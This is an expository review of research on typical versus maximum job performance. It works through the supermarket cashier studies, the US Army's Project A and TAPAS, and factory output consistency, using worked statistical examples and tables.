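The reading survey in the table is the PISA assessment of 2009, which tested more than 460,000 pupils in 65 countries. Researchers estimated how much effort fell during the test from how much worse pupils did on later questions. The fall was .09 standard deviations in Finland and .28 in Greece. Tiredness may explain some of it, but country rankings in reading still partly reflect how long teenagers will persist at a test that has no effect on their grades.

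When people take an ability test without trying their hardest, their scores may partly reflect how they behave on ordinary days. Carmit Segal (2012) studied a coding speed test from the US military's entrance battery, in which people match common words to four-digit numbers, a task that requires almost no knowledge. A national sample of young Americans took it with no reward for doing well, and their scores predicted their earnings 23 years later, even after Segal controlled for education and for scores on the battery's other tests, which did not measure speed. She concluded that the coding scores reflected a willingness to work when nobody offers a reward. Another possible explanation is that fast, accurate scanning is a skill that employers pay for. Segal addressed this partly with an experiment in which payment raised the scores of about a third of participants, whose SAT scores were no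 lower than everyone else's.

If personality affects ability scores more when stakes are low, conscientious people should do relatively better on low-stakes tests. Kyllonen and Kell compared some published figures. Conscientiousness correlated between −.03 and −.05 with college admission scores, but .20 and .29 with intelligence in two studies where little depended on the result. Kyllonen and Kell call the comparison cursory. Also, data on admission scores usually come from students whom a college has already accepted. Colleges consider school grades as well as test scores, and conscientious students tend to get better grades. An accepted student with a modest test score probably had good grades, so the correlation between conscientiousness and test scores will be lower among accepted students than among all applicants. This could explain some of the difference that Kyllonen and Kell attribute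 to stakes.

High stakes do not guarantee maximum performance either, because some people do worse under pressure. Ackerman reports that test anxiety correlates negatively with a wide range of abilities, though less able people may also have more reason to be anxious. Other people try hard with nothing to gain, as most of Segal's unpaid participants apparently did, so stakes are only one reason people accept an instruction to do their best.

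In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied Cronbach's distinction to job performance, and they faced the same issue when testing cashiers. A cashier has more reason to hurry through the test cart if she thinks her time will affect her pay than if she thinks the test is a researcher's exercise. The tester asks for her best in either case, but can't tell from her time alone whether she gave it.

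## The supermarket cashier studies, 1988 and 1993

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli published their study of cashiers, *Relations between measures of typical and maximum job performance*, in 1988. Sage reprinted it in a 2008 collection.

Psychologists who found a weak correlation between a hiring test and job performance had usually compared two very different things, such as a vocabulary score and a supervisor's opinion. A cashier's work allowed a closer comparison, because scanning groceries is much the same task in a test as on an ordinary shift, and a store can measure its speed in the same units both times. If the two speeds were only weakly correlated, a difference between the tasks could not be the reason.

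### Why a test should bring out ability

Sackett and his colleagues set three conditions for maximum performance: workers know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and are evaluated over a period short enough for them to stay focused. In *Further Exploration of Typical and Maximum Performance Criteria* (1993), Cathy DuBois joined the same three researchers to sharpen these definitions. They spelled out the link to effort that Campbell's scheme suggests, and argued that a worker under observation "has little choice but to expend effort on the task in question" unless she wants to be disciplined.

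Klehe and Latham draw two predictions from this argument: people should perform better when tested, and they should differ less in how hard they try. Only the second effect can change how workers rank. Suppose Ana can scan 21 items a minute at full effort and Dev can scan 24, but on ordinary shifts Ana works at 95% of her capacity and Dev at 60%. Ana then scans about 20 items a minute on those shifts and Dev about 14. On a test cart where both work at full effort, Dev is faster, with 24 to Ana's 21. If the test had only made each of them 5% faster than usual, Ana would have stayed well ahead.

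Neither cashier study measured effort. Klehe and Latham list the 1988 study among the many that had no *manipulation check*, meaning a measure of whether the conditions had the intended psychological effect. Klehe and Anderson add that hardly any of the early studies reported whether people did better under maximum conditions. Researchers began to test the assumption in laboratory experiments only in the 2000s.

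Of the three conditions, acceptance of the instruction is the hardest to verify, because a cashier could hear the instruction and still scan at her usual pace. *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* describes the same problem in a later test of how well people deal with other cultures. The researchers had signed consent forms as evidence that participants knew about the evaluation, and the time limit was well below that of a college admission test. All the participants also knew that they were supposed to do their best, but the researchers conceded that they had no guarantee that anyone did.

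### The requirements for a fair comparison

Researchers can easily produce a low correlation between two measures of performance by accident. In a 2007 article quoted by Klehe and Latham, Sackett wrote that a clean comparison needs measures that use the same method, are equally specific, cover the same period and are both reliable. The 1988 paper had already called for the measures to be equally reliable.

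Each requirement removes a different source of false disagreement. If a store compared a timed cart with a supervisor's rating, the halo in the rating would lower the correlation even if cashiers worked the same way in both settings. If it compared scanning speed on the cart with overall performance on ordinary shifts, it would be comparing one part of the job with the whole. Timing matters because a cashier tested in her first week will know more produce codes by her sixth month. Klehe and Anderson also point out that many new employees go through a "honeymoon" and lose some motivation once they discover a job's disadvantages, so a cashier's first few weeks may not be typical of her later work.

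Later field studies often broke these rules. According to Klehe and Latham, some measured maximum performance in an assessment center, where the situations differ from those of daily work. Others used a person's best result from a run of ordinary work as her maximum. That result may come from an unusually easy day, and it meets none of the three conditions, since nobody told her that the day would count.

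Even a careful comparison is complicated by the difference in length between a short test and a long period of observation. Klehe and Latham point out that the long period can include tasks that the test leaves out, and that the test rests on far fewer observations. In a month, a cashier deals with expired coupons, customers without enough cash and bags of chips too crumpled to scan. A standard cart leaves out most of these problems, which makes the test fair to every cashier but slightly different from the job.

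### The test carts and the scanner records

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli studied two samples of cashiers, one of 635 and the other of 735, from 12 supermarket chains. They measured maximum performance by recording cashiers' speed and accuracy as they rang up standard carts of groceries, which took only a few minutes. For typical performance, they used the stores' electronic scanner records of the cashiers' speed and accuracy during ordinary work.

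The design met most of Sackett's requirements unusually well. Both measures recorded the same activity, and neither depended on anyone's opinion. Scanners made this possible, because without them a store would have had to send someone to watch the cashiers, who would probably have noticed.

Typical and maximum performance "correlate only slightly", according to Cascio and Aguinis's summary. The samples were large enough to rule out chance differences in who took part as the explanation. If the true correlation were zero, 95% of samples of 635 people would show a correlation between about −.08 and .08, and the margin around a modest positive correlation is about as narrow.

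The correlation is weaker than we would expect from the motivation argument if ability and motivation vary about equally. In the earlier toy model, a test that removes all differences in motivation correlates .71 with ordinary work. For the correlation to fall to .42, the figure from the 2012 meta-analysis, motivation would need nearly five times the variance of ability. That is conceivable for a job that most people learn to do competently within weeks. But it is a strong claim about cashiers, which is a reason to look for other things that might have lowered the correlation.

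Measuring accuracy poses another problem because errors are rare. Suppose a careful cashier makes a mistake on 1% of items and a careless one on 2%, and each rings up a cart of 100 items. On average the careful cashier will make one mistake and the careless one two, but the careless one will do at least as well about 39% of the time. A few minutes are enough to roughly estimate someone's speed, but not her error rate unless she makes a lot of mistakes.

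The two measures of accuracy are also harder to match than the two measures of speed. The tester knows what is in a standard cart and can check every price, but nobody has such a list for an ordinary customer's groceries. A scanner record can show that a cashier corrected an entry, but not the mistakes that neither she nor the customer noticed.

### Why did supervisors' ratings follow the test?

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli also compared both measures with supervisors' ratings of the cashiers. The ratings correlated more strongly with speed and accuracy under test than with speed and accuracy in ordinary work. This is surprising, since supervisors form their opinions over months of ordinary shifts.

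One possible reason is that supervisors see cashiers at their best. If Dev speeds up whenever his supervisor walks past, she will remember him working much as he did on the test cart. She may also form her impression during the Saturday rush, when a long line gives every cashier a reason to hurry. Her rating would then cover the right months but give too much weight to the times when cashiers work hardest.

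Alternatively, supervisors may care more about skill than about effort. Suppose a rating consists of a cashier's ability plus some fraction of her effort, and that ability and effort vary equally and independently. If the two measures of speed contain no random error, the rating will correlate more highly with the test than with the register whenever that fraction is below √2 − 1, or about .41. So the result is compatible with the motivation account if supervisors give effort that little weight, whether because they don't value it or because they don't see it.

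A third explanation does not involve effort. If the scanner records differed partly because some cashiers worked busier shifts, a sensible supervisor would allow for that in her ratings. Her ratings, like the cashiers' times on a standard cart, would then reflect their real speed more closely than the records did. The ratings would have followed the test because both left out the differences between shifts.

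The ratings make it less likely that the times on the test carts were mostly random error, which would have correlated poorly with everything, including the ratings. Since the ratings correlated more strongly with the test than with months of ordinary work, the test must have measured something fairly stable about the cashiers.

### Mental ability and group differences in 1993

If maximum performance depends more on ability than typical performance does, tests of mental ability should predict maximum performance better. DuBois and her colleagues examined this among supermarket cashiers. Klehe and Anderson report that general mental ability predicted the cashiers' maximum speed slightly better than their typical speed.

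The direction of the difference supports the theory, but little can be concluded from its size. Suppose that the test cart measures ability alone and that mental ability affects ordinary speed only through skill at scanning. The mental test's correlation with typical speed should then equal its correlation with maximum speed multiplied by the correlation between the two speeds. For example, if the mental test correlates .20 with maximum speed, it should correlate .14 with typical speed when the two speeds correlate .71, and .08 when they correlate .42. Mental tests predict job performance weakly to begin with, so either difference would look small, even though .08 is less than half of .20.

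Random error can also hide the difference. A few minutes of scanning give a noisier measure of speed than a month does, and the noise in the cart test lowers the mental test's correlation with maximum speed but not with typical speed. Correcting each correlation for the reliability of its own speed measure would avoid this bias.

The more serious limitation is that, as Klehe and Latham note, DuBois and colleagues used only predictors of maximum performance. They did not measure how motivated the cashiers were. Motivation should predict speed on ordinary shifts but not on the cart, so measuring it would have provided a sharper test. Mental tests can predict maximum speed better than speed on ordinary shifts because of anything that adds irrelevant differences to the scanner records, including which shift a cashier works. Researchers began to compare broader sets of predictors in 2001.

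The 1993 paper also compared White and Black cashiers on typical and maximum performance. This comparison matters in practice in the United States, where an employer whose hiring test rejects many more applicants from one group may have to show that the test predicts job performance. The employer then has to choose whether to use typical or maximum performance as the criterion.

A gap between groups that has a single cause can still differ in size on the two measures, because psychologists usually express such gaps in standard deviations. Suppose one group has less experience on average and scans half a standard deviation more slowly at full effort, while both groups try equally hard. On a test that removes all differences in effort, the gap is .50. In ordinary work, where effort varies as much as ability, speeds are more spread out, so the same gap in items per minute is .35 standard deviations.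 A larger gap on the test therefore does not show that the slower group was further behind there than in daily work. Finding that out requires comparing the gaps in items per minute.

### Explanations other than motivation

The simplest alternative explanation is random error, which lowers the correlation. It is likely to affect the test more than the scanner records, because the records average over many more items. The ergonomists Orr and Waters cite estimates of 500 to 1,000 items an hour. At the lower figure, a cashier who works 20 hours a week scans 40,000 items in four weeks, or 400 times as many as in a test cart of 100 items. If the time for each item varied independently, random error would be 20 times as large on the cart as in the monthly average. The difference is smaller than that because items scanned on the same shift share a line, a scanner and a cashier's mood. Testing each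 cashier on several carts on different days would reduce the error, and the correction for attenuation can adjust for much of the rest. The supervisors' ratings suggest that random error did not dominate the test.

Differences between stores are harder to correct for, because they are not random. Logile's *Check This Out*, a guide from a vendor of retail software, explains that some lanes are set up so that the cashier scans and bags each item in one motion. On others she passes the items along, and either she or a colleague bags them later. A cashier's recorded speed will depend on which arrangement she works under. Suppose that Ana and Ben work in a store with baggers, that Chloe and Dev work in one where cashiers bag the groceries themselves, and that nobody has to bag anything in the test. Their speeds in items per minute might be:

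| Cashier | Store | Ordinary shifts | Under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | With baggers | 20 | 22 |
| Ben | With baggers | 18 | 18 |
| Chloe | Without baggers | 16 | 24 |
| Dev | Without baggers | 14 | 20 |

In each store, the cashier who is faster in the test is also faster on ordinary shifts, but across all four cashiers the correlation between the two measures is exactly zero. Twelve supermarket chains are likely to differ in their equipment and lanes, so pooling their cashiers without allowing for these differences could make a good test look useless. An analyst can avoid this by calculating the correlation within each store and averaging across stores.

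The flow of customers can cause the same trouble within a single store, since cashiers who regularly work quiet mornings can look slower than they are. This is the most troublesome alternative to the motivation explanation because the pattern is almost the same. Both effort and customer flow make scanner records vary in a way that test results do not. Two measures of speed cannot distinguish a cashier who slows down because she is bored from one who slows down because nobody is in line. A researcher would need to compare cashiers who worked the same hours, or measure their effort directly, to tell them apart.

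The test may also have been unfamiliar or stressful for some cashiers. A standard cart might contain vegetables that one chain rarely sells, and a cashier who is quick on her own might fumble with a tester beside her. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, speeds should rise from one practice cart to the next, and speeds on the later carts should agree better with those in ordinary work. Nerves would be harder to remove, because a test of maximum performance requires that cashiers know they are being evaluated.

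Finally, the two settings may require different abilities. Orr and Waters report that a cashier can handle nearly 6,000 pounds of groceries in a shift. A cashier with a bad shoulder might keep up for five minutes but fall behind by the fourth hour, however hard she tries. Patience with difficult customers and knowledge of unusual transactions also affect her speed over a month more than her speed on a standard cart. Klehe and Anderson note that Campbell questioned in 1990 whether motivation alone accounts for the difference between typical and maximum performance, and the demands of a cashier's shift give good reason to share his doubt.

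Independent evidence nevertheless suggests that cashiers differ in effort on ordinary shifts. *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes a large study in which Mas and Moretti used scanner data to measure cashiers' work rates. Some cashiers consistently worked much faster than others. When a shift change brought in colleagues who were 10% more productive on average, the slow cashiers sped up by 4%. The fast ones did not slow down when paired with a slow colleague.

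The slow cashiers evidently had capacity to spare, because they could not have become more skilled in the few minutes since their colleague arrived. That fits the claim that people hold back on ordinary shifts and that some hold back more than others. But the gain was only 4%, which would take Dev from 14 items a minute to about 14.6, still far behind Ana. A fast colleague puts much less pressure on a cashier than a tester with a stopwatch does, so we can't tell from the 4% how much effort the slow cashiers were withholding. The gain does show that a cashier's register record depends partly on who else is working, which is another influence that a test cart leaves out.

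Chance and random error in the test are unlikely to explain the weak correlation. The evidence gives the motivation account some support, but it does not separate effort from customer flow, differences between stores or abilities that matter only over a full shift. Whichever explanation is right, the test is a weak guide for a manager who wants to promote the fastest cashier on the floor. The explanation matters more to someone who wants to make cashiers faster, since better incentives won't help a cashier who is slow only because no customers are waiting.

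### How later writers used the finding

Some later writers have credited the study with more than it could show. Cascio and Aguinis wrote in 2001 that Sackett and his colleagues found employees more likely to perform at maximum levels when they knew that someone was scrutinizing them closely. But awareness of evaluation was part of how the researchers defined maximum performance. The correlation between cashiers' speed under test and their speed on ordinary shifts doesn't show whether awareness makes them faster. To show that, the researchers would have had to vary only awareness and compare average speeds.

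The same article is more convincing on hiring. Like Guion and Campbell, Cascio and Aguinis think the mismatch between full-effort tests and ordinary work may partly explain why selection methods have rarely accounted for more than 25% of the differences in job performance, a correlation of about .50. *Test Development and Use* (Cascio and Aguinis, 2005) tells employers to decide which kind of performance they want to predict before they design a study to validate a test.

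Whether a study measures maximum or typical speed affects estimates of what a test is worth. Klehe and Latham cite a warning from John Boudreau, who studies the economics of personnel decisions, that a mismatch between predictor and criterion distorts these estimates. The usual formula multiplies the benefit per hire by the validity coefficient, which is the test's correlation with job performance. If a test correlated .20 with maximum speed and .14 with typical speed, a store that used the first figure to estimate the gain in everyday checkout speed would overstate the gain by more than 40%.

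Few researchers followed up the cashier studies in the decade after 1993. In 2007 Sackett called the work on typical and maximum performance "my biggest disappointment", because psychologists had studied the distinction so little compared with how useful he thought it was.

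## What soldiers can do and what they will do: the US Army's Project A, results from 1990

Few psychologists followed up the cashier studies, but the US Army was already paying for a much larger study of job performance, Project A, which began in 1982. Its researchers separated soldiers' proficiency, which they called what a soldier *can do*, from effort and conduct, which they called what he *will do*. They found that different tests predicted each. These categories correspond only partly to maximum and typical performance.

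Project A grew out of a scoring error. The American armed services admit recruits on the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which tests verbal and mathematical skill, technical knowledge and speed. Between 1976 and 1980, the services converted its raw scores with faulty tables that scored weak applicants too high. This *misnorming* let in large numbers of recruits who should have failed. Congress wanted to know how much it mattered, but the services couldn't say, because much of their evidence linked ASVAB scores only to training results. The Navy's wartime psychologists had found that a test that predicts training grades may not predict performance afterwards. Congress therefore demanded proof that the ASVAB predicted job performance, and the services set up a joint program to look for it.

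Project A was the Army's share of that program but soon outgrew the original purpose. Campbell and Zook (1991), in *Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel*, explain that for a moderate extra cost the Army could also try out new tests of temperament, interests, spatial ability and coordination. The first editor is the John Campbell whose account of performance and its three choices most of this literature uses. At the time, the Army took in 90,000 to 130,000 recruits a year and assigned each to one of about 275 occupations. The researchers picked 19 of these occupations, which together took in 45% of recruits.

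Project A's researchers studied two main groups of soldiers. For the concurrent sample, they took about 9,500 soldiers who had joined in 1983 and 1984, and in 1985 tested them and measured their job performance at the same time. For the longitudinal sample, they tested more than 49,000 recruits as they entered the Army in 1986 and 1987, and later measured the job performance of about 11,000 of them.

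### Five criteria from 31 scores

The most expensive measures were the *hands-on tests*, which are work samples. A tank crewman might load and unload the main gun, and a soldier in any job might put on a gas mask or take a bearing with a compass, while a scorer checked each step. The researchers built job-specific hands-on tests for nine of the 19 occupations, including infantrymen, truck drivers, medics and clerks.

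Soldiers also took written tests of what they had learned in training and on the job. Scores on such tests are related to practical skill. Smith cites a 1984 meta-analysis by Hunter and Hunter in which job knowledge tests correlated .78 on average with performance on work samples, although that average is based on only 11 results.

For the ratings, the researchers wanted two supervisors and four peers per soldier, all of whom had worked with him for at least two months or knew his work well. They got an average of 1.9 supervisors and 3.1 peers. The sum of the Army-wide ratings had a reliability of .65 for supervisors and .58 for peers. Peers were a sensible addition because they work beside a soldier all day, so he would find it difficult to impress them by working harder only when a sergeant is nearby.

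Finally, the researchers collected administrative records of awards, disciplinary actions, speed of promotion, rifle scores and results on the Army's physical readiness test.

All this came to 31 scores per soldier, or somewhat fewer in some jobs. The researchers reduced them with factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together across people. They settled on five criteria:

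| Criterion | Kind | What went into the score |
|---|---|---|
| Core technical proficiency | Can-do | Hands-on and written tests of tasks specific to the job |
| General soldiering proficiency | Can-do | Hands-on and written tests of tasks common to all soldiers |
| Effort and leadership | Will-do | Ratings of effort, leadership, job skills and expected performance in combat; awards |
| Personal discipline | Will-do | Ratings of integrity, self-control and obedience to regulations; disciplinary actions; speed of promotion |
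| Physical fitness and military bearing | Will-do | Ratings of fitness and appearance; score on the physical readiness test |

The statistical model had two further factors, one for the written tests and one for the ratings. They allowed for some soldiers being simply good at paper tests and some making a good impression on everyone who rates them.

A single version of the model fitted all nine jobs well. The correlations it implied typically differed from the observed ones by about .05. But the researchers had developed the model partly from the same data and adjusted some estimates by hand when the first attempts produced impossible values, such as correlations above 1. This made a good fit likely, so a new sample would be a fairer test.

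### What ability and temperament predicted

McHenry, Hough and colleagues (1990), in *Project A Validity Results*, examined how well the tests predicted the five criteria among soldiers in the concurrent sample. They had complete data on 289 to 597 soldiers in each of the nine jobs. The main results, averaged across jobs, were:

| Criterion | Cognitive ability | Temperament | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
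| Core technical proficiency | .63 | .26 | .63 |
| General soldiering proficiency | .65 | .25 | .66 |
| Effort and leadership | .31 | .33 | .42 |
| Personal discipline | .16 | .32 | .35 |
| Physical fitness and military bearing | .20 | .37 | .41 |

The cognitive column uses four ASVAB scores (verbal, quantitative, technical and speed). The temperament column uses four scores (achievement, dependability, emotional adjustment and physical condition) from a new questionnaire, the Assessment of Background and Life Experiences. Each figure is a *multiple correlation*, the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted combination of the scores.

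The researchers lowered every figure because the best weights for one group of soldiers always fit the next group a little less well. They also raised the figures to correct for range restriction, but did not correct for random error in the criteria.

Range restriction is easier to deal with here than in most concurrent studies, because the Army had selected these soldiers on the ASVAB itself.

The correction was still large. In an analysis that pooled the nine jobs without it, ASVAB scores correlated .46 with general soldiering, rather than .65, and .11 to .21 with the three will-do criteria. Temperament scores correlated .13 with general soldiering and .30 to .36 with the will-do criteria. The correction therefore makes ability look stronger, but even without it, ability predicted proficiency much better than temperament did, and temperament was the better predictor of conduct.

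The last column of the table matters most to an employer who already uses an ability test. Adding temperament to the ASVAB improved the forecast of proficiency by .01 at most, but it improved the forecast of effort and leadership by .11, discipline by .19, and fitness and bearing by .21. If the Army had judged its selection tests only by how well they predicted soldiers' scores on hands-on and written tests, it would have concluded that temperament was not worth measuring.

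A multiple correlation can't be negative, so the .20 between ability and fitness doesn't mean that cleverer soldiers were fitter. Taken separately, the verbal and technical scores correlated slightly negatively with fitness and bearing (−.07 and −.08), and the speed score slightly positively (.07). The .37 for temperament depends a good deal on the physical condition scale, on which soldiers report how fit they are. Their reports help predict fitness but aren't much of a measure of temperament.

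Surprisingly, scores on a questionnaire about the kinds of work soldiers liked correlated .35 with core technical proficiency, more than temperament did, but only .13 with discipline and .12 with fitness. The correlation with proficiency varied by job. For liking machines and construction, it was .41 among vehicle mechanics but −.19 among clerks and military police. One possible reason is that people who like engines spend more time learning about them. If so, a mechanic's best performance on a test partly reflects what he chose to do on many ordinary days, much as Ackerman argued about vocabulary.

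### Recruits tested before they had a record

The concurrent sample was a weak test of the temperament questionnaire, because soldiers answered it after they had spent time in the job. A soldier with two punishments for lateness might describe himself as undependable. His answers would correlate with his disciplinary record even if nobody could have predicted that record when he enlisted. The longitudinal sample avoids this problem because its members answered the questions on entry.

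In *Selection Validation, Differential Prediction, Validity Generalization, and Classification Efficiency*, a chapter of Campbell and Deirdre Knapp's 2001 book on the project, Oppler, McCloy and colleagues describe the sample used to check the first-tour results. Researchers gave the performance measures to 6,815 soldiers in the jobs with hands-on tests, but had complete data on only 3,163 of them. Many soldiers had never taken the new tests. Others had taken them but failed a check for random answering, so the researchers discarded their scores. To avoid losing so many people, Oppler and colleagues also analyzed each set of tests separately, using everyone who had valid scores on that set.

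The five criteria also fit the new sample. *Building and Retaining the Career Force* (Campbell and Zook, 1994) reports that the structure of performance stayed highly consistent from training through the first tour and into the second, when soldiers had served 41 to 63 months. By then some were junior leaders, and the model needed a sixth component.

The ASVAB also continued to predict proficiency in the second tour. Official ASVAB's *Validity Information*, a page from the test's own program, gives a correlation of .69 between ASVAB scores and core technical proficiency. This group included only soldiers who had re-enlisted, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the .63 from the first tour. But it is evidence against the idea that ability matters only while people are learning a job.

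The change of design mattered most for how well temperament predicts conduct, which neither of these results measures. The longitudinal sample also could not show how real applicants would answer. Its members took the questionnaire after the Army had accepted them, so they had less reason to fake than applicants would.

### Temperament testing of applicants from 2009

The Army kept looking for measures that would add to the ASVAB. One later project combined a concurrent study of just over 600 soldiers with a longitudinal study that followed about 11,000 to three points in their careers. *Validating Future Force Performance Measures (Army Class)* (Allen, Knapp and Owens, 2016) presents the project's concluding analyses.

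In May 2009 the military's entrance stations began giving applicants a personality test called the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS). Applicants choose between paired statements that sound about equally attractive, so they can't improve their scores just by agreeing with everything admirable. By the fall of 2016, 915,578 applicants had taken the test.

In *Tier One Performance Screen Initial Operational Test and Evaluation*, Knapp and Kirkendall (2018) compared the scores with later records and ratings to see how much TAPAS improved on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, the part of the ASVAB used to decide whether someone may enlist. They had records such as attrition for 480,138 soldiers, training data for 43,647, and data from soldiers' units for 7,228.

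TAPAS helped most in predicting the motivational side of performance, including physical fitness, discipline and adjustment to Army life. The largest gains came from its Will-Do composite, a combination of its scales. Its Can-Do composite is also a personality score, named for what it is supposed to predict.

Knapp and Kirkendall divided soldiers with below-average ability scores into two ability bands and, within each, compared those in the bottom tenth on TAPAS with the rest. The bottom tenth had about 5% more disciplinary incidents in the upper band and 8% more in the lower one. They were also more likely to leave early, by 1.2 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the band and on whether the researchers looked at 6, 12 or 24 months.

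These differences are modest, but an organization that trains tens of thousands of people a year can save a lot of money by reducing attrition by a few percentage points. The true relations may also be stronger than the measured ones. The training ratings had low reliability, and the researchers couldn't estimate the reliability of the ratings in the units because only one supervisor rated each soldier there.

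The TAPAS results support Project A where its own design was weakest. These people took the test as applicants, when they had a reason to make themselves look good, and their scores still predicted conduct that ability tests predict poorly. Even after seven years of data, Knapp and Kirkendall said only that TAPAS held promise for selection.

### Is can-do performance the same as maximum performance?

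Project A's definitions seem to match the distinction between maximum and typical performance. Project A defined core technical proficiency as how well a soldier can carry out the central tasks of the job, "given a willingness to do so", which is very close to what Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli meant by maximum performance. Effort and leadership covered whether others could count on a soldier to carry out assigned tasks, even in adverse conditions. Campbell and Zook's 1991 report itself pairs "can do" with maximal performance and "will do" with typical performance.

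The hands-on tests also meet at least two of the three conditions for maximum performance, since soldiers knew that someone was scoring them and each task was short. It is less certain that they met the third, which is that soldiers accepted an instruction to do their best. The tests were part of a research project, and some soldiers evidently didn't take the new predictor tests seriously, since they gave random answers that had to be discarded.

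Unlike the two measures of cashiers' speed, the can-do and will-do criteria cover different activities, such as firing a tank's main gun and obeying regulations. Suppose every soldier performs exactly as well on ordinary days as under test, in both gunnery and discipline, so that maximum and typical performance correlate perfectly for each. If skill at gunnery correlates only .20 with discipline, a can-do measure of gunnery will also correlate only .20 with a will-do measure of discipline. With a reliability of .60 for each measure, the observed correlation would be .12. Someone who read that figure as the correlation between maximum and typical performance would conclude that the two were barely related, even though in this example they correlate perfectly within each activity.

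Project A's measures leave gaps when sorted by activity and by the conditions in which people were working:

| Activity | Tested, with the soldier asked for his best | Observed over ordinary months |
|---|---|---|
| Technical tasks | Hands-on tests; written tests of the knowledge behind them | Ratings of job skills |
| Staying fit | Physical readiness test | Ratings of fitness |
| Keeping the rules | No measure | Ratings of discipline; disciplinary actions |

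The can-do criteria are mostly in the top left of the table and the will-do criteria mostly in the bottom right, so comparing them changes the activity along with the conditions. A clean comparison would stay within one row, where only the conditions differ.

The can-do and will-do labels also don't fit all the measures the researchers put under them. The physical readiness test measures maximum performance, since soldiers have to do their best while someone counts and times them, but its score is part of a will-do criterion. That placement is defensible because few people pass a fitness test without months of exercise that nobody made them do, but the same reasoning applies to a mechanic's knowledge of engines, which counts as can-do.

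Effort and leadership is the most mixed of the five. Besides effort, it includes ratings of technical skill and of how well the soldier looks after his equipment. It also includes ratings of how he would behave in combat, which most raters in 1985 must have had to guess.

The can-do and will-do scores also differ in how they were measured, with tests supplying all of the can-do scores and ratings supplying most of the will-do scores. Campbell and Zook found, as they had expected, that criteria measured the same way correlated more highly than criteria measured differently. Even so, the two can-do criteria correlated only .53 on average.

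To see how much the measurement method affected the results, the researchers recalculated the performance scores after removing the factor common to the written tests and the factor common to the ratings. Without the written-test factor, the correlation between cognitive ability and core technical proficiency fell from .63 to .47. Skill at taking written tests therefore explains some of the original correlation, but far from all of it.

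The change in effort and leadership was more striking. Once the researchers removed what the ratings had in common, the score's correlation with cognitive ability rose from .31 to .46, while its correlation with temperament fell from .33 to .31. A criterion classed as will-do was now more closely related to ability than to temperament. Campbell and Zook concluded that the adjusted score reflected both maximal and typical performance. The results for discipline and fitness hardly changed.

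This adjustment may have removed too much. If a soldier gets high marks for everything because his raters like him, the common factor is halo, and the researchers were right to remove it. But a soldier may also get high marks for everything because he does everything diligently. In that case the common factor includes some of the motivation that will-do criteria should measure, which would explain why the remainder looks more like ability.

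Campbell and Zook also compared each soldier's overall rating with his total score on the hands-on tests. Assuming a reliability of about .60 for both, they estimated the corrected correlation at about .34. They reasonably concluded that performance on a standardized job sample is an important part of performance but by no means all of it. An overall rating covers punctuality, leadership and much else that no hands-on test included, so this correlation does not estimate the same thing as the cashier results.

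Project A's best evidence on maximum and typical performance comes from the technical tasks, because the tests and the ratings covered roughly the same activity. Soldiers took hands-on and written tests of their job's technical tasks, and supervisors and peers rated how well they handled the job's core responsibilities. In seven of the nine jobs, the researchers' model allowed the core rating to be related both to tested technical proficiency and to effort and leadership. In six of those seven, the rating was more closely related to effort and leadership. Among medics, for example, the *factor loading*, which works much like a correlation, was .59 for effort and leadership and .10 for tested proficiency. Clerks were the exception, with loadings of .25 for effort and leadership and .34 for tested proficiency.

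That is roughly what the motivation account predicts for technical work on ordinary days. The model's separate ratings factor should have absorbed much of the halo, but perhaps not all of it, and raters who can't easily judge a medic's technical skill may infer it from how hard she works. The Army had nothing like a checkout scanner to record how well soldiers did the same tasks when nobody was testing them.

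## How one person's performance varies over time: research from the 1940s to the 2020s

Anyone who measures typical performance assumes that a worker has a usual level. The Army had no continuous record of ordinary work to check this against, but many factories did, because they counted what each worker made. In 1944 the psychologist Joseph Tiffin compared the output of 203 hosiery workers in two successive weeks and found a correlation of .96. He concluded that a person's production is "a relatively fixed and permanent characteristic". Some of that agreement came from differences in the workers' experience, and when Tiffin removed their effect in 1952, the correlation fell to .85.

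Harold Rothe spent three decades examining the same question in other plants. In his first study, published in 1946, he recorded the output of 16 butter wrappers every 15 minutes for eight days. A wrapper's pattern of fast and slow periods on one day was almost unrelated to her pattern on another. He then turned to longer periods and correlated workers' output in one week with their output in the next. Chomiak (1980), in *A Study of Autocorrelations for Performance Consistency*, collected his results:

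| Workers | Published | Extra pay for extra output | Median correlation between successive weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate dippers | 1951 | Yes | .85 |
| Machine operators | 1959 | Yes | .78 |
| Foundry workers, four departments | 1978 | Yes | .67 to .82 |
| Coil winders | 1958 | No | .64 |
| Welders | 1970 | No, recently abolished | .52 |
| Machine operators in another plant, two periods | 1961 | No | .48 and .53 |

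Every group with an incentive was more consistent than every group without one, though the lowest correlation with an incentive (.67) was only slightly above the highest without one (.64). Rothe came to regard consistency as a sign that an incentive was working. But he kept changing how high the correlation had to be, from above .90 in 1947 to .65 in 1978, so his later data never tested a fixed prediction. The groups also did different jobs, which may explain some of the differences.

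His idea fits the motivation account of maximum performance. If extra pay keeps everyone's effort high, effort will vary less from week to week, and workers will differ mostly in skill, which changes slowly. But incentives could also raise the correlation between weeks by increasing lasting differences in motivation, if some people care more about the extra money and so work harder every week. The correlation would rise in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

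### How far the ranking drifts in three years

Successive weeks are a lenient test, because little has time to change. Chomiak used the pay records of 46 experienced women at a clothing factory, covering 179 weeks from 1977 to 1980, and correlated every week with every other. All of them worked for piece rates. These are the average correlations for selected intervals:

| Weeks apart | 27 sewing machine operators | 19 folders, packers and other workers |
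|---|---|---|
| 1 | .90 | .96 |
| 4 | .85 | .94 |
| 13 | .79 | .91 |
| 26 | .74 | .89 |
| 52 | .70 | .87 |
| 104 | .65 | .85 |
| 156 | .62 | .87 |

The decline slows over time. If the sewing correlation had kept falling by a tenth of its value each week, as it did in the first week when it fell from 1 to .90, it would have been below .01 after a year, but it was still .70. Some characteristics of these women, presumably including skill, affected their output for years, while other influences lasted only weeks. Chomiak fitted curves that level off at .55 for the sewing machine operators and .78 for the others, although she chose those limits by eye.

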